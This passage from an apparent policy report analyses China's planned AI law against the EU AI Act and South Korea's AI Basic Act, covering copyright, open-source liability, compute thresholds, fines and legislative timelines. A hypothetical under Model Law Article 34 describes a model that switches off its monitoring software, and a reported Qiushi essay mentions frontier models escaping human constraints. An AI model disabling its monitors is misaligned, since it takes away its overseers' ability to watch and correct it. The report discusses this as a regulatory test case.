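The first Model Law and the professors' draft differed most on copyright. Article 24 of the professors' draft would let developers train on other people's works without asking or paying if the use has a different purpose or function from the original, does not interfere with the work's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would also have to identify the source conspicuously.

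CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* describes this as allowing training on copyrighted material in most cases. In the case of the illustrator in Caixin's question, the developer probably meets the first condition, because training a model differs from looking at a picture. But if the finished model's pictures in the illustrator's style sell for a few yuan each, the illustrator could argue that they destroy the market for the originals. The article doesn't specify whether judges should consider only the training or also the model's output, so the dispute might still end up in court.

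The duty to name sources is also hard to fulfil. Developers may train a model on billions of pages, and a list that long would be of little use to an ordinary reader. They have a reason to keep the list vague, because copyright owners could use it to find companies to sue.

The Model Law's drafters took a narrower approach in version 3.0, recommending clear fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). In return for using authors' works freely, a developer would have to let the public use its model. But authors would still receive no money, and a rich company could release one open model to gain free data while keeping its best model closed.

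Promotion and control are hardest to combine for open-source AI. The Supreme People's Court's September guidance includes a liability exemption for it. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University gave CCTV two reasons for the exemption: anyone can download an open model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer usually earns nothing from these copies and cannot supervise them. Shen also called a failure to develop "the greatest insecurity" and said that the guidance's drafters had argued most about whether rules would hold back the industry.

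The exemption is fair for a volunteer who shares a small translation program, but less appropriate for a large company that releases a model it knows can break into networks. Regulators can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the last chance to prevent harm is before release. A law could protect open-source developers from claims over later misuse and still require the most capable open models to pass the same tests as closed ones.

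Hangzhou's draft AI regulation already partly combines the two ideas. It would exempt some open-source data and, according to 每日商报, introduce graded security assessments for open source. A national law could apply the same principle to models and reserve the strictest grade for a handful of developers.

### What "healthy development" means

Officials have mostly used the phrase "healthy development" (健康发展) to describe their project. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2024 already applied it to AI, and both plans of May 2026 repeat it. The phrase can support either promotion or control, depending on whether the reader stresses "development" or "healthy".

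The phrase "healthy development" also appears in rules that mainly restrain the industry. The first article of this spring's ethics measures, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, lists the industry's healthy development as one of the measures' purposes. The professors' draft uses the same phrase to introduce a law full of subsidies, so readers can infer little from it about how strict a text will be.

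When a law's main purpose is support, Chinese lawmakers usually put 促进 (promotion) in the title, as in the Private Economy Promotion Law and most of the city AI regulations. The State Council did not call its project an AI promotion law. The wording suggests that officials want growth they consider orderly and see control as a way to keep it orderly. This leans slightly towards promotion because it justifies limits by their benefit to the industry, but it still allows strict limits.

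The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in 2025 to spread AI through the economy, is a clearer sign of official enthusiasm. A ministry that must get hospitals, factories and schools to use AI will not welcome a long approval process. Yet even here the government mixes promotion with control. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the AI Plus document beside official opinions on AI agents from 2026, whose title includes both "standardized application" and "innovative development".

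Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that legislation should put encouraging innovation and supporting development "in a prominent position". Zhi wants the law to protect investment in research and give companies room to make mistakes. He also wants strict rules on personal information and protection against discrimination by algorithms. In the same interview, Dai Xin said the law should first set a minimum level of safety, then leave companies moderate freedom above it. Dai added that society needs protection because the industry depends on public trust.

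### Officials on catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have discussed severe AI risks for several years, mostly in international settings. In 2023 China attended the first global AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and endorsed its Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, also joined foreign colleagues in calling for "red lines" that developers must not cross. Wang and colleagues describe these ideas as circulating among China's technical elite, which falls short of including them in a bill.

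Within China, such warnings have appeared mainly in guidance. The government drafted version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with research organisations and leading companies and released it in September 2025, a year after the first version. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presents the framework as a response to both the opportunities and the growing risks of AI's rapid progress. Companies are likely to find the framework workable because they helped to write it.

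When the NDRC's Jiang Yi promised an "AI Law" in July 2026, he also said that humans must lead the development of AI, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. In November the commission promised safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, Caixin reported. That cycle begins with design and training, so if a law made the standards enforceable, they could cover the period before release, which current rules mostly do not cover.

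The strongest warning came that same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

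Officials read Qiushi to learn which opinions the Party leadership considers acceptable, so a ministry that wants mandatory tests for frontier models can now cite the essay without seeming alarmist. But the essay is about global governance, and its readers may conclude that China needs international agreements more than new duties for its own companies. It also does not commit the State Council to any provision of a law.

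Scholars and officials have moved in somewhat different directions. The Model Law added incentives and liability protection between 2023 and 2025, while official language about loss of control became much stronger in late 2026. The government could borrow detailed articles on subsidies, filing and copyright from the scholars' drafts, but it would have to write much of the law on dangerous capabilities itself.

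### Looking for a common purpose

The people who drafted the two texts mostly deny that they have to choose between promoting AI and controlling its risks. The 2024 symposium that brought them together opens with the argument that safety and development are equal aims and form a "dialectical unity". Much ordinary regulation does serve both aims. Crash tests make buyers trust cars more, and a hospital is more likely to buy diagnostic software that an independent body has checked.

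Wang Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, tries to avoid the conflict by giving the law a different purpose. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang argues that lawmakers are stuck trying to balance efficiency, safety and innovation. Wang would make trust the law's central aim, because people and companies can use AI with confidence only if the law makes clear what they can expect.

Trust helps explain why companies benefit from rules, but it is a poor guide for a regulator making a difficult decision. If a laboratory finds a serious fault that nobody outside knows about, people may trust the product more if the laboratory hides the fault than if it announces it. The regulator would need to ask whether people have good reason to trust the product, which is a question about safety.

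Xu and Zhang (2024) take a more practical approach in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*. They want clear minimum safety requirements, partly to stop officials from treating every use of AI as a security problem. Under their plan, general rules would apply to all AI and special rules to particular uses. Firm minimum requirements could help companies, since officials would have less reason to invent their own case by case. Procuratorate Daily reported that experts had a more ambitious goal, for AI legislation to eliminate technical risks. No law could achieve that, and a regulator that took the goal literally would approve very little.

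### Two duties in one statute

Shenzhen already has a law that both promotes AI and controls its risks. The 2022 regulation has "promotion" in its title, with four chapters on research, infrastructure, uses and support, followed by one on governance. Most of these provisions can coexist easily. For example, a city can pay for a computing centre and also require a risk assessment of medical AI.

The Model Law sets fines for companies that breach their duties, but none for failing to carry out its chapter on promotion. On paper, then, controlling risks should take priority over promoting AI when the two conflict. In practice, an official may worry more about losing a local AI company than about a risk that has not yet caused an accident.

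Article 34 of the Model Law (version 1.0) is a good test of whether the law should first promote AI or control its risks. Suppose a developer supplies a model to 300 businesses, then discovers that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it and traces the fault to training. Under the article, the developer must tell the businesses and suspend the product until it has solved the problem.

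The regulator then calls the developer to a meeting under Article 54. The developer promises to fix the model within a month and meanwhile adds a filter, which it believes will prevent any harm. Article 54 allows a company to continue if it makes such a promise and can effectively prevent harm. The regulator may still order a suspension if it thinks harm is possible, but does not have to. Article 54 may therefore let the developer continue even though the other article requires it to stop.

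The National AI Office would have to decide, and Article 12 makes it responsible for both developing and managing AI. A suspension would hurt 300 businesses immediately, while the danger might never materialise, so the office's staff would have a strong reason to accept the filter. The professors' draft has a similar problem, because the departments that supervise companies would also coordinate data for the industry and organise a catalogue of recommended models.

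Lawmakers could solve this in one statute. They could let a company keep operating while it fixes faults that cause limited, repairable harm, such as a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours. If a fault could kill people, disable essential services or let a system escape its operators' control, the system would stay suspended until an independent test showed that the repair had worked, regardless of any promise from the company or duty to promote AI.

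This clause would sometimes stop a harmless product, and the company would lose money while it waited for the test. Lawmakers could reduce these losses by setting a deadline for the test and allowing a quick appeal. They would also have to give the decision to people not responsible for the industry's growth, either in a separate agency or in a safety body whose orders the National AI Office could not overrule.

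## What the EU and South Korean laws show

The European Union and South Korea have each passed a general AI law, so both sides of the Chinese debate can cite existing statutes. The EU's AI Act mostly controls risks. South Korea's AI Basic Act also does some of this but gives more space to developing the industry. Lawmakers amended both laws before the toughest parts took effect, so it is hard to call either a success or a failure.

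### How the EU's AI Act works

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), binds companies directly in all 27 member states. It also covers foreign companies if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their AI's results. Most duties depend on what a system is for. They apply to "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and "deployers", who use it in their work.

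The Act has banned several uses since February 2025:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment in unrelated parts of life
- predicting from a personal profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately
- reading people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
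- inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

Companies may sell "high-risk" AI only if they meet certain conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A listed system is not high-risk if it does only a minor task, such as sorting files into folders, unless it profiles people.

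The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for gaps and bias, keep technical documents and logs, and make the system accurate, secure and open to human control. Before selling the system, it must also confirm that these requirements are met. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself, without an outside inspector. This process is much lighter than the permit in the first Chinese Model Law, which a company would need before starting development.

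The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter because they have no single use to classify them by. Developers must document the model, tell companies building on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

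A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just above the threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Chinese law currently imposes no such duty on developers.

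The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute and can add smaller models it considers dangerous. Chinese drafters could easily copy this arrangement by putting the duty in the law and the threshold in a lower-ranking rule.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover for a banned use, €15 million or 3% for most other violations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving officials misleading information. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small ones.

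### Why the EU changed its dates

The EU's main duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay would give more time to companies using AI to analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications. Parliament and the member states adopted the amendments as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

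| Provision | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

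According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the delay occurred because European bodies had not finished the technical standards and many countries had not set up the authorities and inspection systems. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements such as "accuracy" with no agreed way to show that they did.

Opponents of a comprehensive law can fairly reply that a broad law makes this problem worse, since one deadline depends on standards for many industries. When China introduced its labeling requirement for AI content, it avoided the problem by bringing the rule and the mandatory standard into force together. A Chinese AI law could do the same by starting each group of duties only when its standard is ready.

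The amendments also moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's general regime to the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can exempt them from parts of the AI Act where sector law already protects people equally well. These changes lend some support to Zhi Zhenfeng's objection that AI does very different jobs in different industries. But the EU kept the general law as the minimum standard, which the machinery rules must match.

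Some changes made the Act stricter. Under the new bans, a company may not sell an image generator designed to undress people in photos, or an ordinary one that lacks reasonable safeguards and lets users easily and repeatedly produce such pictures. The AI Office gained power over AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and over AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. It can now inspect these companies' premises, demand access to their systems and impose daily penalties until they comply.

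The amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. This weakens the argument that a statute cannot keep up with AI, though the CAC finished its companion chatbot rules in about half that time. Changing a law quickly also has drawbacks, because companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, and guides such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* gave recruiters a deadline that no longer holds.

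### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one law, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Assembly passed the law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Of its 46 articles, 17 support AI technology and the industry, and six set out companies' duties, according to the official contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

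The support covers training data, data centres, business clusters, start-ups, specialist staff and the cost of using AI products. The government must also write regular master plans. The first under the Act, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Yang Seung-yeop, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), describes the Act as a mixture of the European emphasis on basic rights and the American emphasis on industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

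Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks of duties for companies: transparency, safety for the most powerful models, and wider duties for "high-impact AI". The Act bans no uses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, most AI systems are not regulated, and neither is AI for national defence.

South Korea's law classes AI as high-impact if it is used in a listed area and can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear sites, transport, school assessment, police use of biometrics, government decisions, and judgements about individuals such as "employment and loan assessments". The government can add more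 areas by decree.

A company must determine for itself whether its product is high-impact. If unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. The draft decree described in Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* would give the ministry 30 days to answer. The company behind a high-impact system must manage the system's risks, be able to explain its results as far as technology allows, protect users, have people supervise it and keep records. The company must also publish the main measures it takes, except for trade secrets.

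The transparency duties also cover generative AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses AI, and must label what it produces. Digital Today reports that a small logo is enough while the output stays inside the service, but that a picture users download or share needs clearer labelling. Deepfakes must carry a label that people can easily recognise, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

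The third track covers systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would fall well short of the South Korean threshold, but would just exceed it with a trillion parameters and the same training text. The enforcement decree adds conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives or rights. Developers of systems that meet all the conditions must assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, prepare for accidents and report the results to the ministry.

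The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about US$20,400). IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative where a foreign company needs one, and disobeying an order to stop or correct something. PYMNTS reports that a missing label can also lead to a fine of 30 million won. Shin & Kim explains more precisely that the ministry first orders the company to fix the label, so it would fine only a company that refused.

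### Ten months in force

South Korea's law has been in force for a little over ten months. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT promised companies a grace period of at least one year before any fines, and help in the meantime. Companies therefore have no reason to expect a fine before late January 2027.

The government has also interpreted "high-impact" very narrowly. AJP reports that at the launch, the government said only vehicles at Level 4 or above currently met the threshold. These vehicles drive themselves, at least in certain areas, without a person ready to take over. The statute names hospitals, loans and jobs, but most companies in those fields seem to have little to do under the law for now. Industry observers expect the category to grow quickly as AI improves.

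The ministry that makes this decision is also responsible for helping the industry grow. Its narrow reading may simply reflect how often a person still makes the final decision in other fields. But one would also expect a narrow reading from an agency with both roles, like the National AI Office in China's Model Law.

On 30 December 2025, three weeks before the Act took effect, lawmakers amended it to promote AI by supporting AI institutes, start-ups and public-sector demand, according to Digital Today. In May 2026 the ministry proposed the detailed rules, which Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarises. The rules would create a procedure for identifying AI products that public buyers should consider first. They would also add job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region to the groups with poor access to AI, whose views policymakers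 must hear.

To control AI, the South Korean government mostly issued guidance. It published five guidelines, on transparency, safety, identifying high-impact AI, the duties that apply to high-impact AI, and impact assessment. In August it added *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a set of ethical principles whose preface lists overreliance on AI, disinformation, changes to jobs and fair payment for training data as new problems.

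Critics attacked the Act from both sides before it had been tried in practice. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would make Korean AI less competitive. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, criticises the Act's design. It calls for a narrower definition of an AI system and less rigid rules on research funding, and warns that because the Act combines a strategy, an industrial policy and a regulation in one statute, a flaw in one part could damage the whole.

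Ten days before South Korea's Act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing calls to start discussing amendments immediately, because lawmakers had written it before they fully understood how fast the technology would develop and how each industry would use it. Zhi gives almost the same reason for postponing a Chinese law. South Korea's experience shows that a country can pass a law anyway and keep revising it, but companies must then follow a law whose meaning depends on the ministry's latest guidance.

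### The three systems side by side

The last column of this table is nearly empty because the Chinese government has not published a draft. The table includes relevant statements from officials where there are any.

| Question | EU | South Korea | China's present rules | A Chinese AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rank | Regulation, directly binding in every member state | Statute, with details in a decree | Mostly departmental rules; one article in the Cybersecurity Law | No draft; officials promise "comprehensive legislation", and one spoke of an "AI Law" |
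| What triggers a duty | The system's purpose; for models, general use and training computation | Generative AI, high-impact uses, training computation | Mostly offering a service to the public | No draft |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶, with further conditions | None | No draft |
| Content | Marks on AI output; two bans on sexual material | Notices and labels | Labels, and a duty to deal with illegal content, including political content | No draft |
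| State support | Sandboxes and simpler paperwork for smaller firms | 17 articles on technology and industry | Plans, city laws and general promises in the Cybersecurity Law | No draft; the stated aim is "healthy development" |
| Regulator | National authorities and the AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT | CAC, with several ministries | No draft |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 30 million won (about US$20,400) | 200,000 yuan (about US$28,000) in the AI rules; far more under some other laws | No draft |

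South Korea's AI Act is a full statute, but its highest fine is lower than the one in China's measures on companion chatbots, which are a departmental rule. A statute allows lawmakers to set serious penalties but doesn't require them to. Whether a Chinese AI law would replace the present trivial fines with serious ones therefore depends on its penalty articles.

China is also much stricter than the EU and South Korea about ordinary chatbots, requiring filing and tests before launch. The other two mainly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to label its output. For software that makes decisions about people, or for very large training runs, the order is nearly reversed. Chinese regulators first addressed the content that AI produces for the public, while the EU started with AI's effects on individuals.

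### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a program that scores CVs. An employer uses it on the 500 applications it receives, and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The program learned from the employer's past decisions, so it gives lower scores to people with career gaps, many of whom are mothers.

The EU AI Act clearly classes this program as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the minor-task exception cannot apply because the program profiles people. Recital 57 explains that such systems can perpetuate discrimination against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities and ethnic minorities.

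The seller will have to check the training data for bias, which should reveal the problem with career gaps. The seller may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if it cannot find and correct a bias any other way, but must delete the data afterwards. It must then document the program, check its own compliance and register the program in an EU database. The employer must have a competent person oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform applicants and workers' representatives. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the program played.

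But these duties don't start until 2 December 2027. If the seller puts the program on the market before then, it can keep selling the same version without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. A program that changes often would lose this exemption fairly soon, but the exemption also gives the seller a reason not to fix a biased version. Once the duties apply, a seller with a yearly turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000, or 3% of that turnover.

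One part of the law, the ban on reading emotions at work, already applies, and the Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. If the seller added a feature that judged applicants' emotions in video interviews, the ban would cover it.

The Korean Act also names employment, but a program must significantly affect basic rights to qualify, and the government said at launch that only highly automated vehicles did. The seller could ask the ministry for a decision. If the ministry decided that the program qualified, the seller would have to manage the risk of bias, explain the main reasons for a score and provide for human supervision. Otherwise, the seller would have few duties under the Act, though it would still have to give notice if the program used generative AI.

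The employer might have no duties under the Act. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) explains that the Act regulates companies that develop AI or offer services based on it, while someone who only uses a tool to make their own content is a "user". An employer that buys the program for its own hiring would probably be a user too. An employer that built the program itself could rely on another exception, because the notice and labelling duties don't apply to AI that a company uses only for its internal business. In either case, the Act may not ensure that applicants learn that software rejected them.

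In China, the seller needs no AI filing if it supplies the program only to employers. A public recruitment website that ranks candidates would probably fall under the rules on recommendation algorithms, but these deal mainly with the person who sees a ranking and much less with the people in it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the employer must assess beforehand how automated decisions will affect people and explain significant decisions on request.

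All three places have data protection laws that give people rights against decisions made by software alone. Whether those rights help here depends on what counts as "alone". The employer will argue that its recruiter chose from the top 20. The 480 applicants the program cut can answer that no person read their CVs, which seems the better argument.

The example also shows what a comprehensive AI law could add in China. At present an applicant has to suspect the software, ask the employer about it and perhaps sue. The EU Act puts a duty on the seller, who can find the bias once and correct it for every employer. The Chinese professors' draft includes a right to a new decision, which would help one applicant but leave the program unchanged.

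### What is known about costs

The best-known cost figures for the EU Act are forecasts. The Commission estimated in its original April 2021 proposal that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, or roughly 4%. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, and the company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The estimates came from consultants who listed the tasks the law would create, then multiplied the hours needed by typical wages.

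For a small firm without a quality management system, the same study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, more than the whole product costs in the Commission's example. Supporters and opponents of the Act can both cite credible numbers because the cost of complying depends on whether a firm already has such a system. A large medical device maker does, but a start-up with ten employees probably doesn't. The 2026 amendments address this by letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified system, which the original Act reserved for the very smallest.

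These figures are also old, as the Commission made them for a draft without the rules on general-purpose models and before anyone had seen the standards. The 2026 amendments state that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected and that keeping the old dates would have risked a significant increase in costs, but they give no amounts.

The Startup Alliance, an industry support group, surveyed 101 South Korean AI start-ups in late 2025, shortly before the country's AI Act took effect, and found that only 2% had a proper plan for complying. The survey was small and came from a group that advocates for start-ups. It did not measure compliance costs, and some firms may have been unprepared because the Act requires little of them.

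There is no good evidence yet that either law has made AI safer or slowed its development. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not begun, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. South Korea has suspended fines while spending heavily on AI, so growth in its AI industry would be weak evidence of the rules' effect. Even after the EU duties start, researchers will need to separate the law's effect from the effects of changes in chips, investment and models. Chinese lawmakers who want a clear result will probably have to wait until at least 2029.

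China's lawmakers can learn about drafting much sooner. The EU has already seen the effects of making duties due before the standards are ready, and South Korea has seen the effects of leaving a ministry to interpret the law's central category.

### What China wants to copy or avoid

Chinese officials have not presented either law as a model for their own. The NDRC's remarks about Chinese characteristics and China's own experience don't support predictions that China will copy the EU Act. They don't rule out borrowing either, since Chinese officials rarely publicize foreign sources.

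Scholars have taken a similar tone. Zhi told Legal Daily that China must base its choice of legislative path on its own conditions. In the same interview, Dai Xin argued that China could reuse for AI the tools it had already tested in regulating social media, online games and e-commerce. Those tools work best on services with many public users, and are less obviously suited to a hiring program that only a recruiter sees or to a model still in training.

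The EU is cited most often, mostly as a warning. The delay of the AI Act strengthens Yao Xu's case against copying European digital law. But Yao is open to the EU's risk classes, and other scholars have studied the Act to find what China can use.

The scholars' drafts borrow more from foreign laws than the speeches suggest. One draft has a category of "critical AI" that resembles the EU's high-risk systems. The Model Law's highest fine is 4% of revenue, the same percentage as in the EU's data protection law. Both drafts apply to foreign companies whose AI affects people in China, and the EU and Korean laws have similar provisions. But on copyright, the professors' draft is more favorable to developers than EU law, which lets copyright owners opt out of having their work used for commercial AI training.

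South Korea's Act gets much less attention in this debate than the EU's, although it is closer to what Chinese officials describe. Article 1 refers to the "sound development" of AI, which is nearly the State Council's phrase. A Chinese version could keep the chapters on promoting AI, the short list of duties and the use of a decree to fill in the details. Under Article 5, other statutes prevail where they have special provisions, so the Act can supplement existing law, as a short Chinese law would have to.

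The State Council could adopt the structure of South Korea's law without its weak enforcement. South Korea's fine is too small to matter to a large developer, and its threshold for the most powerful models is so high that many capable ones fall below it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would fill the largest gap in China's present system, because they require tests for serious risks and can apply before a developer releases a model. Chinese companies that sell powerful models in Europe already have to prepare for those rules, so complying with similar ones at home would cost them less than starting from nothing.

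## Whether a law will come, and how soon

In June 2023 the State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plan, and journalists reported that China would have a bill before the end of the year. By May 2025 the plan no longer listed the bill. Forecasts based on the statements made in 2026 need to account for that earlier failure.

### The dates set in 2017

The State Council first set dates for AI law in a development plan of July 2017. Its targets were regulations in some areas by 2020, the "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations" by 2025, and "more comprehensive" ones by 2030 (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation*, 2017).

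China could meet its 2030 target with a fuller set of separate laws, even though the target sounds like a promise of a comprehensive AI law. The Chinese phrase in the target (更加完善) means "more complete" and differs from the term officials used in 2026 (综合性, "comprehensive").

China met the 2025 target in much the same way, at least on paper, by adding an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee gave the amendment its first reading in September 2025 and received 162 public comments, according to China Daily's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reported that the committee passed it on 28 October. The amendment went from first reading to passage in under two months, in the same year that the AI bill disappeared.

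### The bill that disappeared

The State Council and the legislature have described the subject in different words since 2023.

| Released | Plan | How it refers to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2023 | Standing Committee, 2023 | No AI law |
| 6 June 2023 | State Council, 2023 | "Draft AI Law" (人工智能法草案), in the preparatory list |
| 7 September 2023 | Standing Committee, five-year list | No AI bill; a clause on AI's "healthy development" |
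| 8 May 2024 | Standing Committee, 2024 | Legislative projects on AI's "healthy development", in the preparatory tier |
| 9 May 2024 | State Council, 2024 | Probably the draft AI law again |
| May 2025 | Standing Committee, 2025 | Almost the same as in 2024 |
| 14 May 2025 | State Council, 2025 | "Advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) |

The annex to the State Council's 2023 legislative plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 17 bills for submission that year and another 34, including the AI law, in preparation. Two news reports mistook the preparatory list for a schedule. Global Times reported in *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) that the draft "will be submitted" in 2023, and Feng, in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, also expected a draft that year.

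The legislature never adopted that schedule. Its own 2023 plan had come out a week earlier, and NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists no AI law among the plan's new laws. The legislature's five-year list of September 2023, which NPC Observer translated in full, has 130 bills, none of them on AI. A clause after the first 79 bills allows the Standing Committee to take up laws on AI's healthy development if the Party centre's decisions require them.

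The evidence for 2024 is weaker. In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), dated 16 April, the law firm Akin Gump reported that the State Council would submit the draft AI law that year, but the council did not release its plan until 9 May, according to the State Council's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). If the firm was right, the council removed the bill from its plan between May 2024 and May 2025.

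The listing for an AI law had certainly gone by the State Council's 2025 legislative plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). One sentence replaced it, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, and the annex of bills and drafters doesn't mention AI. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", but its priority had in fact fallen.

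The State Council's wording of May 2026 is stronger than its previous wording but weaker than that of 2023. "Speed up" is stronger than "advance", and the council had not previously described AI legislation as "comprehensive". In 2023, however, it had given the bill a title.

The legislature's mention of drafting in 2026 is also less significant than it seems. In its plan for 2024, the Standing Committee had already told "the bodies concerned" to press on with research and drafting, and it repeated the instruction in its plan for 2025.

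### Explanations at the time

No official seems to have explained publicly why the bill disappeared. The closest thing to an explanation came at a June 2024 forum, which Xinhua covered in *Experts Call for Improvement of AI Tech Legislation* (2024). Gan Zangchun, vice-president of the China Law Society, said that people in China did not yet understand AI well enough to legislate on it and that a single comprehensive code might not be feasible. Gan suggested that the Standing Committee could instead issue decisions on specific problems. Fang Xin, who heads a research centre on science and law at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, added that experts still disagreed about many of the legal issues.

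Others saw economic reasons. In March 2025, Zhao Leji promised the full congress more research on AI legislation, and he repeated the promise a year later. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted the 2025 promise as caution at a time when industry wanted growth and China was competing with the United States. Chambers described a "pivot" from a standalone law to promoting AI within the existing legal system, but noted that China was still studying a unified law.

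These explanations are compatible, but none comes from the bodies that write the plans. Officials did give reasons in the similar case of the low-altitude economy, which the Ministry of Justice paired with AI in 2026. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* reports that when NPC deputies proposed a law to promote that industry, regulators agreed in principle but answered that it was still moving from experiments to regulated growth and that no country yet had mature experience to learn from. They preferred to meet urgent needs with a mix of laws and lower-ranking rules. Both reasons also apply to AI, since the EU and South Korea have barely begun to enforce their own AI laws.

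An AI law remained open to public discussion. A month after the 2025 plan came out, Legal Daily put NPC deputies' calls for one on its front page, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*.

### How long other laws took

The best comparisons are two digital laws and one broad economic law. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both entered the previous Standing Committee's five-year list in September 2018. The Private Economy Promotion Law was not on the current five-year list. The Standing Committee announced it in March 2024 (Cao, 2024, *China plans a new private sector promotion law*) and put it in that year's plan in May.

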